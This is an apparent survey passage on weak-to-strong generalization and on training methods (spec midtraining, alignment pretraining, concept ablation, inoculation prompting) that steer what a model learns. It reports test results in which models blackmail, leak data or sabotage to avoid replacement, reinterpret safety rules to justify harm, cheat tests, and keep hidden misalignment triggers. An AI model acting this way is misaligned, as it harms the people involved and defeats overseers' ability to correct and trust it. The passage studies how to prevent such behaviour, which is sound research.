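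This proof shows that weak labels can bring out a concept the student only partly has. However, it requires the weak model to be almost right about the target task already, and in the proof the weak model's errors partly limit how close the student can get to the right direction. The student outperforms its supervisor in that it learns the target task and keeps its other abilities, but the proof doesn't show that it avoids a supervisor's systematic mistakes.

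In *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025) are more pessimistic about ordinary fine-tuning. They treat the fine-tuned model as a compromise between the weak labels and the original model. If both are biased, an equal compromise still leaves at least a quarter of each one's squared bias. They propose prompting the strong model with some weakly labelled examples, having it write new answers, and training on those instead.

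In one example, a weak model answered questions in the style of a pirate but got facts wrong, such as naming John Wayne as the star of a film with Paul Newman. When GPT-3.5 had such answers in its prompt, it kept the pirate style but named the right actor. It had inferred the style from the weak answers and used its own knowledge for the facts.

Somerstep and colleagues prove that this can work under strong assumptions, including that the supervisor's mistakes don't fit any other concept the model has. A weak model's factual errors may come close to meeting that condition. The mistakes of a supervisor who accepts persuasive but flawed proofs do not, because the supervisor's labels also fit the concept of a persuasive proof, which a language model probably has.

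## Raising the salience of the intended concept before training on weak labels

A student is more likely to outperform its supervisor if the intended concept is already easy for it to learn. The confidence loss relies on this, but it can only strengthen whatever the student already favours. Developers can also try to make the intended concept more salient before using weak labels, usually by training the model on other text. This training leaves rival concepts in place and may make some of them more salient too.

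### Predicting the task's text

Burns and colleagues tried this on reward modelling, where ordinary fine-tuning on weak labels had gone badly. Earlier research had found that a language model trained to predict online reviews comes to represent sentiment saliently, although nobody tells it which reviews are positive. Burns and colleagues applied the same idea, which they call generative fine-tuning, to conversations with a chatbot:

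1. They took the text of their comparisons, each of which consists of a conversation and at least two possible replies that people had ranked.
2. They trained the pretrained model to predict this text, including the replies that people had ranked worst, without showing it the rankings.
3. They fine-tuned the resulting model on the weak labels as usual.

The extra step raised the PGR by about 10 to 20 percentage points. It also improved models trained on true labels, so Burns and colleagues applied it to the ceiling model too. For example, if the supervisor scores 60%, the student 61% and the ceiling model 70%, the PGR is 0.10. If the extra step raises the student to 63% and the ceiling model to 72%, the PGR becomes 3/12 = 0.25. Against the old ceiling it would be 0.30, which would overstate how much better the student had learned from its supervisor.

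When Burns and colleagues also used true labels to stop training at the best moment, the PGR reached about 30% to 40%, comparable to their results on the language tasks and chess.

The replies may have leaked useful information. The student never saw the rankings, but people or stronger models may have written some of the replies. A student that learns to predict such replies learns what better writers produce, much as it might from similar text in pretraining. Burns and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment with replies from weaker models only. Without that test, it is unclear how much of the gain would remain on tasks that have no better writer to learn from.

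Burns and colleagues also didn't measure salience directly, but inferred from the better results that it had increased. Under the working definition, a direct test would count how many labelled comparisons the model needs, before and after the extra step, to learn people's preferences and to learn rival features such as reply length.

For the mathematical solutions, this method has the advantage that its text needs no labels, so it could include the forty-page proofs that the supervisor can't check. A model can predict the next line of a proof better if it can tell what follows from what, but also if it can tell a confident writer from a hesitant one. The extra training could therefore make both correctness and tone more salient. Lovering and colleagues' results suggest that the outcome would depend on which became easier to learn relative to the other.

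### A linear probe after the weak labels

Fine-tuning on weak labels can itself make the intended concept easier to read from a model's activations. On a selection of their language tasks, Burns and colleagues fine-tuned the student on weak labels, froze it, and fitted a linear probe to its final activations with true labels. The probe was right 78% of the time on average. A probe on the original model was right 72% of the time, and full fine-tuning on true labels reached 82%, so training on the weak labels closed 60% of that gap.

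The probe was also noticeably more accurate than the fine-tuned student's own answers. The student had learned to represent the truth more accurately than it answered, like Kirichenko and colleagues' classifiers, which could recognise birds but often classified them by the background.

However, the final probe used true labels, which the supervisor of the long proofs doesn't have. Burns and colleagues propose using weak labels to make the concept more linear and then applying probe methods that need only weak supervision. The 78% figure doesn't show that such probes would work. A new probe fitted to the same weak labels might add little, because the student already applies a linear step, fitted to those labels, to the same activations. A small set of trusted labels on easy cases would add new information. For example, Mallen and colleagues trained probes on Alice's easy questions, and the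 probes remained mostly accurate on Bob's hard ones.

The result also doesn't show whether fine-tuning made the supervisor's mistakes more readable along with the truth. If it did, a probe with only a few trusted labels might still learn the wrong concept. Fitting one probe to the true labels and another to the supervisor's labels, both before and after fine-tuning, would show which probe improved more.

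### Wrong labels and ambiguous labels

Both of these experiments used weak labels, some of which were wrong. Most later work on making a concept more salient uses correctly labeled examples that fit more than one rule. Success with these ambiguous examples doesn't guarantee success with mislabeled ones, and the description-length account suggests why.

When the intended rule and its rival both fit every label, the model always learns the shorter one, so text that saves a few bits in stating the intended rule can permanently decide which rule it learns. But when the labels contain systematic mistakes, the text only delays the point at which those mistakes become worth learning. In the earlier example, where 5% of the labels were wrong and a model of the supervisor predicted all the mistakes, each 100 bits saved would delay imitation by only about 350 labels.

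### Identical preferences, different values

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, tested whether text can break such a tie. Some AI companies write a document, called a Model Spec or a constitution, that sets out how their models should behave, and then fine-tune the models on conversations that follow it. Li and colleagues suspect that good behaviour often fails to carry over to new situations because the conversations are consistent with many different principles. They add a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning:

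1. Write a spec that describes the intended behaviour and the reasons for it.
2. Generate a large and varied collection of documents that discuss the spec.
3. Train the pretrained model on these documents, a stage they call model spec midtraining.
4. Fine-tune the model on conversations that show the intended behaviour.

In Li and colleagues' simplest experiment, the conversations expressed preferences about cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. Someone might have these preferences because they favour affordable things or things associated with American culture, or simply as a matter of taste. Li and colleagues wrote one spec that attributed the preferences to affordability and another that attributed them to pro-American values. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, each on documents about a different spec, then fine-tuned both on the same cheese conversations.

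The two models learned different values. The one that had trained on documents about affordability consistently preferred cheaper options in subjects such as art, transport and fashion. The other endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The cheese conversations had covered none of these subjects. Models that Li and colleagues trained on the documents and general instructions, but not on the cheese preferences, showed the values less consistently on new subjects. Both the documents and the cheese examples therefore contributed.

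This clearly shows that earlier training can determine how a model generalizes from identical examples. It doesn't isolate the effect of salience, though, because the specs explicitly connected the cheese preferences to a value. The models may have learned that people who prefer cream cheese do so because it is affordable, rather than becoming more inclined to use affordability in general. Training first on documents that discuss affordability without mentioning cheese would separate these explanations. If the model still extended the cheese preferences to cheap art and transport, that would show that making the value more salient is enough to produce this generalization.

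### An email agent that learns of its replacement

Li and colleagues then applied the method to agentic misalignment, in which a model that can act through software tools does something unethical to preserve itself or protect its goals. In the test, the model works as a company's email agent and learns from the messages that it may be replaced. It could prevent this by, for example, leaking confidential data or endangering an employee.

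The spec for this experiment dealt with self-preservation. It explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why a model with limited knowledge shouldn't assume that good ends justify harmful means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence to encourage calm about the model's replacement. The fine-tuning examples were short conversations with one question and one answer each, and had no tools or long series of emails, so the test was very different from the training.

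Li and colleagues compared their method with fine-tuning on conversations that also included written reasoning, an approach based on a training method called deliberative alignment.

| Model | Misaligned before this training | Fine-tuning with written reasoning | Documents, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

The documents made a much larger difference to Qwen2.5 than to Qwen3, because fine-tuning with reasoning had already removed 40 of Qwen3's 54 percentage points, which left less room for improvement. Neither the documents alone nor the fine-tuning examples alone came close to the combined result. On both models, training on the documents and then on examples without written reasoning also did better than training on examples with reasoning. This could be useful because developers read a model's written reasoning to detect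 misbehaviour, and training the reasoning directly may make it less revealing.

The method also reduced the number of fine-tuning examples needed. Li and colleagues varied the fine-tuning set from 1,250 to 80,000 examples while keeping the documents at 41 million tokens. With the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times less fine-tuning data to reach a similar result. Qwen3 needed about 60 times less when the examples contained no reasoning and about 10 times less when they did. These reductions don't count the documents themselves and are based on only one training run per condition.

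With enough examples that included reasoning, Qwen3 did about as well without the documents as with them. Both versions showed close to zero misalignment, so the test could no longer distinguish them. Li and colleagues take this to suggest that the method might not add much to heavy training on reasoning, but say that harder tests are needed to find out. Written reasoning may reduce the need for the documents by making the examples less ambiguous, since a refusal to leak data fits fewer principles when the reason is given.

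### Rules or reasons

The same method can help compare ways of writing a spec. A developer might write explicit rules for as many cases as possible, or explain the values behind a few rules so that the model can work out what to do in cases no rule covers. Li and colleagues tested three specs with the same five core rules. One contained only the rules, another explained the reasons for each, and a third split each rule into many narrower ones. The two longer specs were the same length, and the researchers generated the same amount of training data from each of the three.

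Both additions reduced misalignment compared with the bare rules. The two additions differed more clearly in how often the models misused a rule, which Li and colleagues define as reinterpreting a safety policy to justify a harmful action. Qwen2.5 did this in 20% of cases with the bare rules, 12% with the more specific rules and 2% with the reasons. For Qwen3, the rates were 6%, 2% and 0%.

A rule stated without a reason is itself an ambiguous example. "Don't disable monitoring" might be based on respect for human oversight or on a wish to avoid accidents, and a model that has learned only the second might disable a monitor it judges to be dangerous. Reasons help identify the intended concept. More specific rules also narrow the possibilities, but only for the kinds of cases their writers anticipated. The experiment doesn't show that reasons are better in general, though, since adding reasons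 and adding more specific rules both worked, and the test covered one family of situations.

### Advice about other people's dilemmas

Anthropic had seen the same kind of misbehaviour in its own Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) concluded that the main cause was a gap in the safety training, rather than later training rewarding such behaviour by accident. The safety training consisted mostly of ordinary conversations without tools, so when Claude had to act as an agent in a dramatic situation, it fell back on what its pretraining text suggested an AI would do. In line with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the test had a name other than Claude.

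Kutasov and colleagues first trained the model on situations much like the test, keeping only the responses in which it behaved well. Then they generated responses to the same kind of situation with an extra instruction, such as to value openness and respect established rules, and removed the instruction before training. These responses were more likely to discuss the ethics of the choice. Finally, they tried training on very different conversations, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. The table shows how often the model misbehaved on three tests involving blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

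| Training examples | Amount of text | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Good behaviour in situations like the test | about 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of situation, with more ethical reasoning | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, in a larger set | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

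Every example in the second row showed the model resisting almost the same temptation as in the test, but training on these examples had little effect. Training on the advice worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about situations like the test. It also improved behaviour in a broader automated assessment, which suggests that the model learned something more general than how to respond to temptations of this kind.

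The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. In the last step of preparing the examples, Claude rewrote each response to fit the relevant part of its constitution more closely. Without that step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%. This is a reason for caution about weak supervision, because skipping the step changed only the quality of the answers and left the subject and form of the conversations the same.

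Another comparison came closer to using a weak supervisor. Kutasov and colleagues selected responses with a preference model, which scores replies by how much people would like them, and training on those responses gave an even worse result than the 15% in the table. They believe the preference model was a poor judge of appropriate behaviour in such situations. So the good results come from examples that a more reliable process produced, and they don't show that a model would still learn a more salient concept when its supervisor makes mistakes.

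### Constitutions and stories

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, written in forms such as blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts, and on stories about AI systems that behave well. Some of the stories describe a character's inner reasoning, such as how it sets boundaries or stays calm in a difficult conversation. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail. Training on a large collection of these documents and stories reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, and the rate was still falling as they added more text.

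Models learned the content of the constitution better from the documents than from conversations with the same information. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that this is because a model already learns facts from documents during pretraining, whereas a conversation might teach it that the assistant tends to invent answers about itself.

A model could learn to recite the constitution without acting on it. To check for this, Kutasov and colleagues compared models trained on different collections of documents. Those that recalled the constitution better also gave answers to open-ended questions that fit it better, and resorted to blackmail less often. This is encouraging, but the models had also trained on different amounts of text. More text could improve recall and behaviour separately, without better knowledge of the constitution causing better behaviour.

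It is also uncertain which part of the stories helps. Kutasov and colleagues designed many of them to show psychological health, but they say that any stories about kind and ethical AI might have worked. Comparing the two kinds of story, matched for length and writing quality, would show whether the model benefits from the specific concept of psychological health or from a generally favourable picture of AI.

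### Text about AI in pretraining

A developer could add such text during pretraining itself. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens and varied only the text related to AI. They gave each model thousands of situations with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals.

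For 2,671 of the questions, they had language models write thousands of documents each about AI systems in similar situations. The AI behaves well in some documents and misbehaves in others. The documents made up about 1% of the training text. For the other 1,503 questions, they wrote no matching documents, to test whether any effect carried over. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before fine-tuning.

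| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing discussion of AI. Tice and colleagues point out that the added documents often show an AI considering a harmful action and deciding against it, whereas a model trained without such discussion has hardly encountered the choice. The result on questions without matching documents shows the model had learned more than particular answers. But all the questions had the same form, so it may have learned to recognise which of two options sounds more responsible. This might not affect what it does over a long task.

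Tice and colleagues then fine-tuned all the models as assistants in the same way. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. Adding the good examples late in training gave most of the benefit. When the researchers added them only in the last 1% of training before fine-tuning, the final rate was 15.2%, compared with 13.2% when they added about ten times as many throughout. Average scores on seven tests of general ability fell by 2 to 4 percentage points.

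Surprisingly, after fine-tuning, the model that had trained throughout on documents about misbehaving AI was less misaligned than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning can more easily target a kind of behaviour that the model has already learned to represent. If so, the documents made the difference between good and bad behaviour more salient, and fine-tuning then determined which of the two the model adopted. This is only one possible reading, since they trained each model once. But when they added such documents later in training, some models remained more misaligned after fine-tuning.

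Tice and colleagues also found that greater exposure to well-behaved AI did not protect a model against emergent misalignment. A salient concept of good behaviour may therefore do little when later training examples directly favour a harmful one.

### What later training does to the effect

Developers continue to train a model after these stages, often with a lot of reinforcement learning, so a concept made salient early may lose its influence. Kutasov and colleagues tested this with four versions of a small Claude model, three of which had trained on documents about the constitution. Those three kept their advantage through reinforcement learning. But the reinforcement learning tasks were designed to make the model harmless, so they encouraged behavior similar to what the documents encouraged. Weeks of training on mathematics and programming might have a different effect.

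Other evidence is mixed. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes one study in which the effects of such documents tended to disappear after developers trained the model to reason, with no clear improvement on more realistic tests. In another study it describes, the effects were weaker when the model had to resist active pressure. Models can also learn the content of documents imperfectly, for instance when the documents contain negations. This matters for specs, which often list things a model should not do.

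Good test results don't guarantee good behaviour in real use either. Kutasov and colleagues report that Anthropic applied their methods to every Claude model released from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude and other AI systems had still directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions. These incidents may have had causes that the methods were never meant to address, since Kutasov and colleagues did not expect the methods to stop a model from learning to exploit flawed rewards.

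### The concept or people's opinion of it

Text about a concept also reveals the opinions of the people who wrote it. An essay on what makes a proof sound shows what the essayist accepts as sound, and a document about a constitution shows what a company wants. Training on such text could make the concept more salient, or it could make the writers' approval easier for the model to predict. For the supervisor of the long proofs, the second outcome would strengthen the rival concept that is hardest to eliminate.

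The experiments so far can't distinguish a model that has learned a value from one that has learned to do what certain people would do or approve of. In the cheese experiment, a model that valued affordability would give the same answers as one that imitated a person with that value. In the email agent test, avoiding harm and doing what the spec's writers would approve of both rule out leaking data.

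A result from Kutasov and colleagues shows that the difference could matter. After training on the documents, their models gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think". The gap persisted even when the fine-tuning data included excellent answers about values, and it persisted in Claude Opus 4.5. A model can therefore learn what a character believes without fully adopting those beliefs in its own answers. Kutasov and colleagues also compared documents describing what Anthropic wants Claude to be like with documents describing how Claude actually behaves, but they scored these comparisons by how well the models knew and expressed the constitution. The scores therefore don't show how the models would judge a case that the constitution's writers had got wrong.

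An experiment on this question would need a concept with known answers and a group of people who consistently get some of those answers wrong. Suppose that a fictional group of teachers judges algebra correctly with one exception: they let students divide both sides of an equation by the unknown. From x² = 3x, they accept the conclusion that x = 3, although x = 0 is also a solution. The experiment could then proceed as follows:

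1. Train a pretrained model on a few texts that reveal the teachers' habit, so that it can learn to predict their verdicts as well as the correct ones. For real people, ordinary pretraining does this.
2. Train one copy of the model on essays in which the teachers explain how to judge a solution. None of the essays mentions dividing by the unknown. Train another copy on the same amount of unrelated text.
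3. Count how many labelled solutions each copy needs to learn correctness, and separately how many it needs to learn the teachers' verdicts. Include solutions on which the two differ.
4. Fine-tune fresh versions of both copies on solutions that the teachers judge correctly, then test them on solutions that divide by the unknown.
5. Repeat the fourth step with the teachers' mistaken labels included, and vary how many there are.

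The third step measures the salience of each concept directly. It might give results like these invented ones:

| Text before fine-tuning | Labels needed to learn correctness | Labels needed to learn the teachers' verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated text | 400 | 900 |
| The teachers' essays | 200 | 100 |

Here the essays have made correctness twice as easy to learn and the teachers' verdicts nine times as easy. The two agree on most solutions, so on those the model would learn faster and seem to have improved. But it would be more likely to accept the incomplete answer to x² = 3x than if it had never seen the essays. If the last figure had stayed near 900, the essays would have raised the salience of correctness but not of the teachers' verdicts.

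A third copy, trained on worked solutions without commentary, would show whether generative fine-tuning avoids the problem. The fifth step would test whether a model keeps using a more salient concept when trained on systematically wrong labels, which the experiments with specs and stories have not tested. The experiment would be harder to design for harm or helpfulness, because there is no answer key separate from people's judgements.

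## Suppressing unintended concepts during training

A developer can also leave the intended concept unchanged and act on the unintended concepts that compete with it. One method blocks an unintended concept during training, so the model has to fit the labels in some other way. Another activates the unintended concept during training, so learning it does little to help the model fit the labels. In both cases, the developer removes the change before the model is used.

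### Removing a concept from the activations

Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, introduced the blocking method, which has four steps:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model as usual and look for directions in its activations that might explain how it generalizes. PCA finds the directions in which fine-tuning changed the activations most, and a sparse autoencoder supplies a list of candidate features.
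2. Read the texts that activate each direction most strongly, and select the directions that seem to stand for unwanted concepts.
3. Fine-tune the original model on the same data, but remove the selected directions from its activations at every training step.
4. Stop removing them once training is over.

To remove one direction, let u be a vector of length 1 that points along it, and let h be the activations at some layer. The model continues its calculation with

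h′ = h − (u · h)u

For example, if h = (5, 0) and u = (0.6, 0.8), then u · h = 3 and h′ = (3.2, −2.4), which has no component along u. The gradient passes back through the same formula, so training does not push these activations along u.

After training on insecure code in this way, models gave about a tenth as many misaligned answers as after ordinary fine-tuning, and they still learned to write insecure code. With directions from PCA, misalignment fell by a factor of 18 in a Qwen model and 6 in a Mistral model. Models trained on fewer examples were much more misaligned at the same level of code insecurity, so the method did not work simply by making the models learn less. These results are better evidence than Nadaf's that one can separate a narrow habit from the broad concept behind it, because Nadaf's similar intervention also stopped the model from learning the bad advice in its training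 data.

Two other tasks are closer to the supervisor's problem, because a misleading cue fitted every training label. In one, the model had to choose the grammatically correct pronoun, which in training always matched the gender stereotype of the profession in the sentence. In the other, each prompt combined two multiple-choice questions, and the model had to learn to ignore one of them. In some cases, removing the unwanted concept during training raised accuracy on tests with the cue reversed from nearly 0% to nearly 100%. Kirichenko and colleagues had needed labelled pictures in which bird and background disagreed, but here no training label contradicted the cue, so a person had to judge which directions were unwanted.

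That judgement is also the method's weak point. The method failed when the two questions concerned subject-verb agreement and pronouns, because the researchers could not isolate such closely related concepts. The supervisor of the mathematical solutions could probably recognise a direction for confident tone, but would find it much harder to recognise one for the supervisor's own approval, because the texts that distinguish approval from correctness are flawed proofs whose flaws the supervisor can't see.

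Blocking a concept may also fail, for instance if later layers reconstruct it from what remains. In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) tried a weaker intervention on a model that was learning to behave like an evil character, removing the training signal along the "evil" direction but leaving the activations unchanged. The model scored 89.6 out of 100 for evil behaviour, compared with 90.0 without the intervention, so removing the signal along one direction is not enough by itself.

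### Asking for the unwanted trait

Inoculation prompting changes the training prompts instead of the activations. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics problems, with every answer written in Spanish and in capital letters. Without a change to the prompts, the model learned both habits. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English if that instruction was absent, but still often in capitals. An instruction about capitals had the reverse effect. The two habits always appeared together in the training answers, so the prompt determined which one the model generalized.

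The same method worked against emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in front of training examples of insecure code, and the model still learned to write such code but gave almost no misaligned answers to other questions. A dataset of harmless but unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, had also caused some misalignment, and the same prompt worked there.

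In a second paper, *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested a misleading cue in restaurant reviews. In the training data, reviews that mentioned ambiance always had high ratings and the others had low ones. The test data reversed this. The best prompt, which told the model during training to rate ambiance reviews higher, recovered most of the accuracy lost to the cue. The researchers also trained a small model entirely on programs that cheated by returning the answer to one visible test. With two of the four prompts that asked for such cheating, the model wrote correct programs more often after training than before.

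### Why the prompt might work

Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt makes the unwanted trait less surprising, which reduces the pressure to change the model's general behaviour. As a hypothetical example, suppose a model gives a Spanish answer a probability of 0.1% without the prompt and 95% with it. The gradient on the model's score for Spanish is proportional to one minus that probability, so the prompt reduces it to about a twentieth of its size. This resembles gradient starvation, except that a developer causes it on purpose and removes the prompt afterwards.

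The best evidence comes from an experiment with invented associations. Tan and colleagues first taught a model to speak German when the prompt was "You are Alice" and Spanish when it was "You are Bob". They then trained it on German answers with various prompts and tested which language it used as Bob.

| Earlier training | Prompt used with the German answers | Language as Bob afterwards |
|---|---|---|
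| Alice speaks German, Bob speaks Spanish | "You are a helpful assistant." | German |
| Alice speaks German, Bob speaks Spanish | "You always speak German." | Spanish |
| Alice speaks German, Bob speaks Spanish | "You are Alice." | Spanish |
| None | "You are Alice." | German |

The prompt "You are Alice" stopped German from spreading only if the model had already learned that Alice speaks German. The prompt was the same in both cases, so the difference must come from what the model had learned about Alice. A similar experiment with capital letters gave a weaker effect.

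Grant and colleagues measured the surprise directly. Before any training, prompts that asked for an evil character reduced the model's surprise at evil text by about half a bit per token, while neutral prompts increased it slightly. In four of Wichers and colleagues' tests, prompts that elicited a behaviour more strongly before training also tended to be better at preventing the model from learning it, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. But in the test with cheating programs, none of the prompts elicited any cheating before training and some of them still worked, so surprise can't be the whole explanation.

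### How much the meaning of the prompt matters

If the explanation is right, only prompts that describe the unwanted trait should work. In the insecure-code experiment, a prompt about code with subtle errors worked, but a nearly identical one that didn't mention errors had no effect. Grant and colleagues found that models trained with neutral or random prompts still learned 95% to 97% of the evil behaviour they would have learned without any defence.

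There are exceptions. Tan and colleagues trained a model on number lists from another model that loved owls, and the trained model came to prefer owls too. Adding "You hate owls" to the training prompts prevented this but "You love birds" did not, so the word "owl" seems to have mattered more than the meaning. Small changes in wording can also matter. "You are malicious" almost eliminated misalignment, but "You are evil" was much less effective.

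Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, offer a rival explanation for part of inoculation prompting's effect. A model that always sees the same prompt in training may learn to show its new traits only when that prompt is present. If so, any fixed prompt could suppress both wanted and unwanted traits when the model is tested without it. In some of their experiments, irrelevant prompts such as a chess player's persona reduced misalignment. Replacing one fixed prompt with thousands of paraphrases often restored the wanted trait, but usually brought back some of the unwanted one. The size of this prompt dependence varied greatly between experiments, and they could not determine how much of inoculation prompting's benefit it explains.

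### Triggers nobody intended

In either case, the model may still have learned the unwanted behaviour and may show it under some conditions. Tan and colleagues found that the prompt "You write secure code" brought out broad misalignment in a model that seemed well behaved without a prompt. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) got the same result with "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", which had no such effect on the original model. In another experiment, they trained ten models on answers that matched Hitler's biography, with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without a prompt, seven of them claimed to be Hitler in at most 1% of their answers. With the training prompt, the nine successfully inoculated models did so almost every time, and they also did so often with the prompt "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

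Asking for insecure code for a security course had seemed to prevent emergent misalignment, but these triggers can still elicit it. Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the test question also mentioned a class. Training a model on its own answers, as reinforcement learning does, reduced the problem in two of three models but didn't eliminate it. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) finds that prompts that bring a behaviour back tend to put the model in an internal state similar to the one it had during training. Similarity in wording is a weaker predictor, so the triggers are hard to guess.

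*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) uses the inoculation prompt only on examples that show the unwanted trait, aiming to narrow the range of prompts that trigger it. The other examples get different prompts, some of which say the opposite. Someone has to sort the examples first, which makes the method less useful for a supervisor's own mistaken labels, since a supervisor who could identify them would correct them instead.

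### Adapters for traits a prompt can't elicit

A prompt cannot make a model do something it refuses to do or doesn't know how to do. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, therefore replaced the prompt with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers can train and attach while the model's own weights stay fixed. The method has three steps:

1. Train an adapter on examples that show only the unwanted trait.
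2. Attach it, freeze it, and train a second adapter on the real data, which show both the wanted and the unwanted trait.
3. Discard the first adapter and use the model with the second.

In one test, the training answers were in French, encoded with a cipher that shifted every letter. The model was meant to learn French but not the cipher, which it could not produce on request. Inoculation prompting failed to keep the model from learning the cipher. With the adapter, the model learned to answer in French, even though its training answers contained no plain French, and it did not reliably use the cipher.

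The adapter has to encode the trait being suppressed. A random adapter of the same size did no better than ordinary training, and an adapter for an unrelated trait helped only somewhat. But the examples used to train the adapter could come from a different source than the main training data, so a developer might be able to reuse one adapter for many tasks.

Riché and colleagues also searched for unintended triggers in three experiments where inoculation prompting had created them. They tried prompts that negated the inoculation prompt, copied its structure or shared its keywords. None of these acted as new triggers in models trained with the basic adapter, probably because the behaviour now depends on the adapter's presence, which users can't recreate with a prompt. An automated search in two of the experiments also found none, though they call this weak evidence. Direct requests could still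 elicit the unwanted trait.

The basic adapter also suppressed more of the wanted trait than inoculation prompting. Two variants that learn when to weaken the adapter preserved more of the trait, but some triggers returned. Averaged over nine experiments, the three adapter versions offered better compromises than the other methods, including concept ablation, but the uncertainty was too large to say by how much.

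### What the model learns instead

All three methods require someone to know which unintended concept to suppress. In concept ablation, a person or another model must recognise it among many directions. A prompt has to describe it, and an adapter needs examples of it. Mallen, a co-author of Wichers and colleagues' paper, points out that the paper's best prompts were quite specific, which assumes that the developer knows how the model will cheat. More general prompts have worked in reinforcement learning, however.

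Suppressing one unintended concept also doesn't determine what the model learns instead. In the example of the mathematical solutions, a model prevented from learning tone could still learn to track the supervisor's approval. Similarly, a model that stops agreeing with a user's false claim still has to work out the right answer, and *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* (2026) reports that inoculation prompting rarely produced such corrections.

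Unlike suppression, making the intended concept more salient, for example with model spec midtraining, requires the developer to describe only one concept, but it leaves every rival available. Suppose that judging by tone, neat layout or correctness would fit the labels equally well, and that these rules take 100, 400 and 1,000 bits to state. If the developer removes tone, the model learns to judge by layout. If the developer instead adds text that shortens the correctness rule to 300 bits, the model still learns to judge by tone. Doing both makes correctness the shortest rule, unless the added text also shortens the rule "judge by what the supervisor approves of" to 200 bits.

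*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* (2026) applied inoculation prompts to two models whose pretraining had included text about well-behaved AI and to one whose pretraining had not. Emergent misalignment fell from about 7% to between 0.2% and 0.3% in all three, which shows that the two methods don't interfere with each other. The extra pretraining text made little difference to misalignment here, so the results don't show that the methods work better together.

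Inoculation has one possible advantage when the unintended concept is the supervisor's approval, because a developer can name that concept without being able to spot the supervisor's mistakes. The training prompt could say "Judge this solution as the supervisor would", and the later prompt could ask whether the solution is correct. If the model can already predict the supervisor, neither the mistaken labels nor the correct ones would change its concept of correctness much, because the training prompt accounts for both. The model would have to rely on the concept it had before fine-tuning. Neither Tan and colleagues nor Wichers and colleagues tested such a prompt, but researchers could do so with the fictional algebra teachers. They could train a model on the teachers' labels with a prompt that names the teachers, then ask without it whether x = 3 is the complete solution of x² = 3x.
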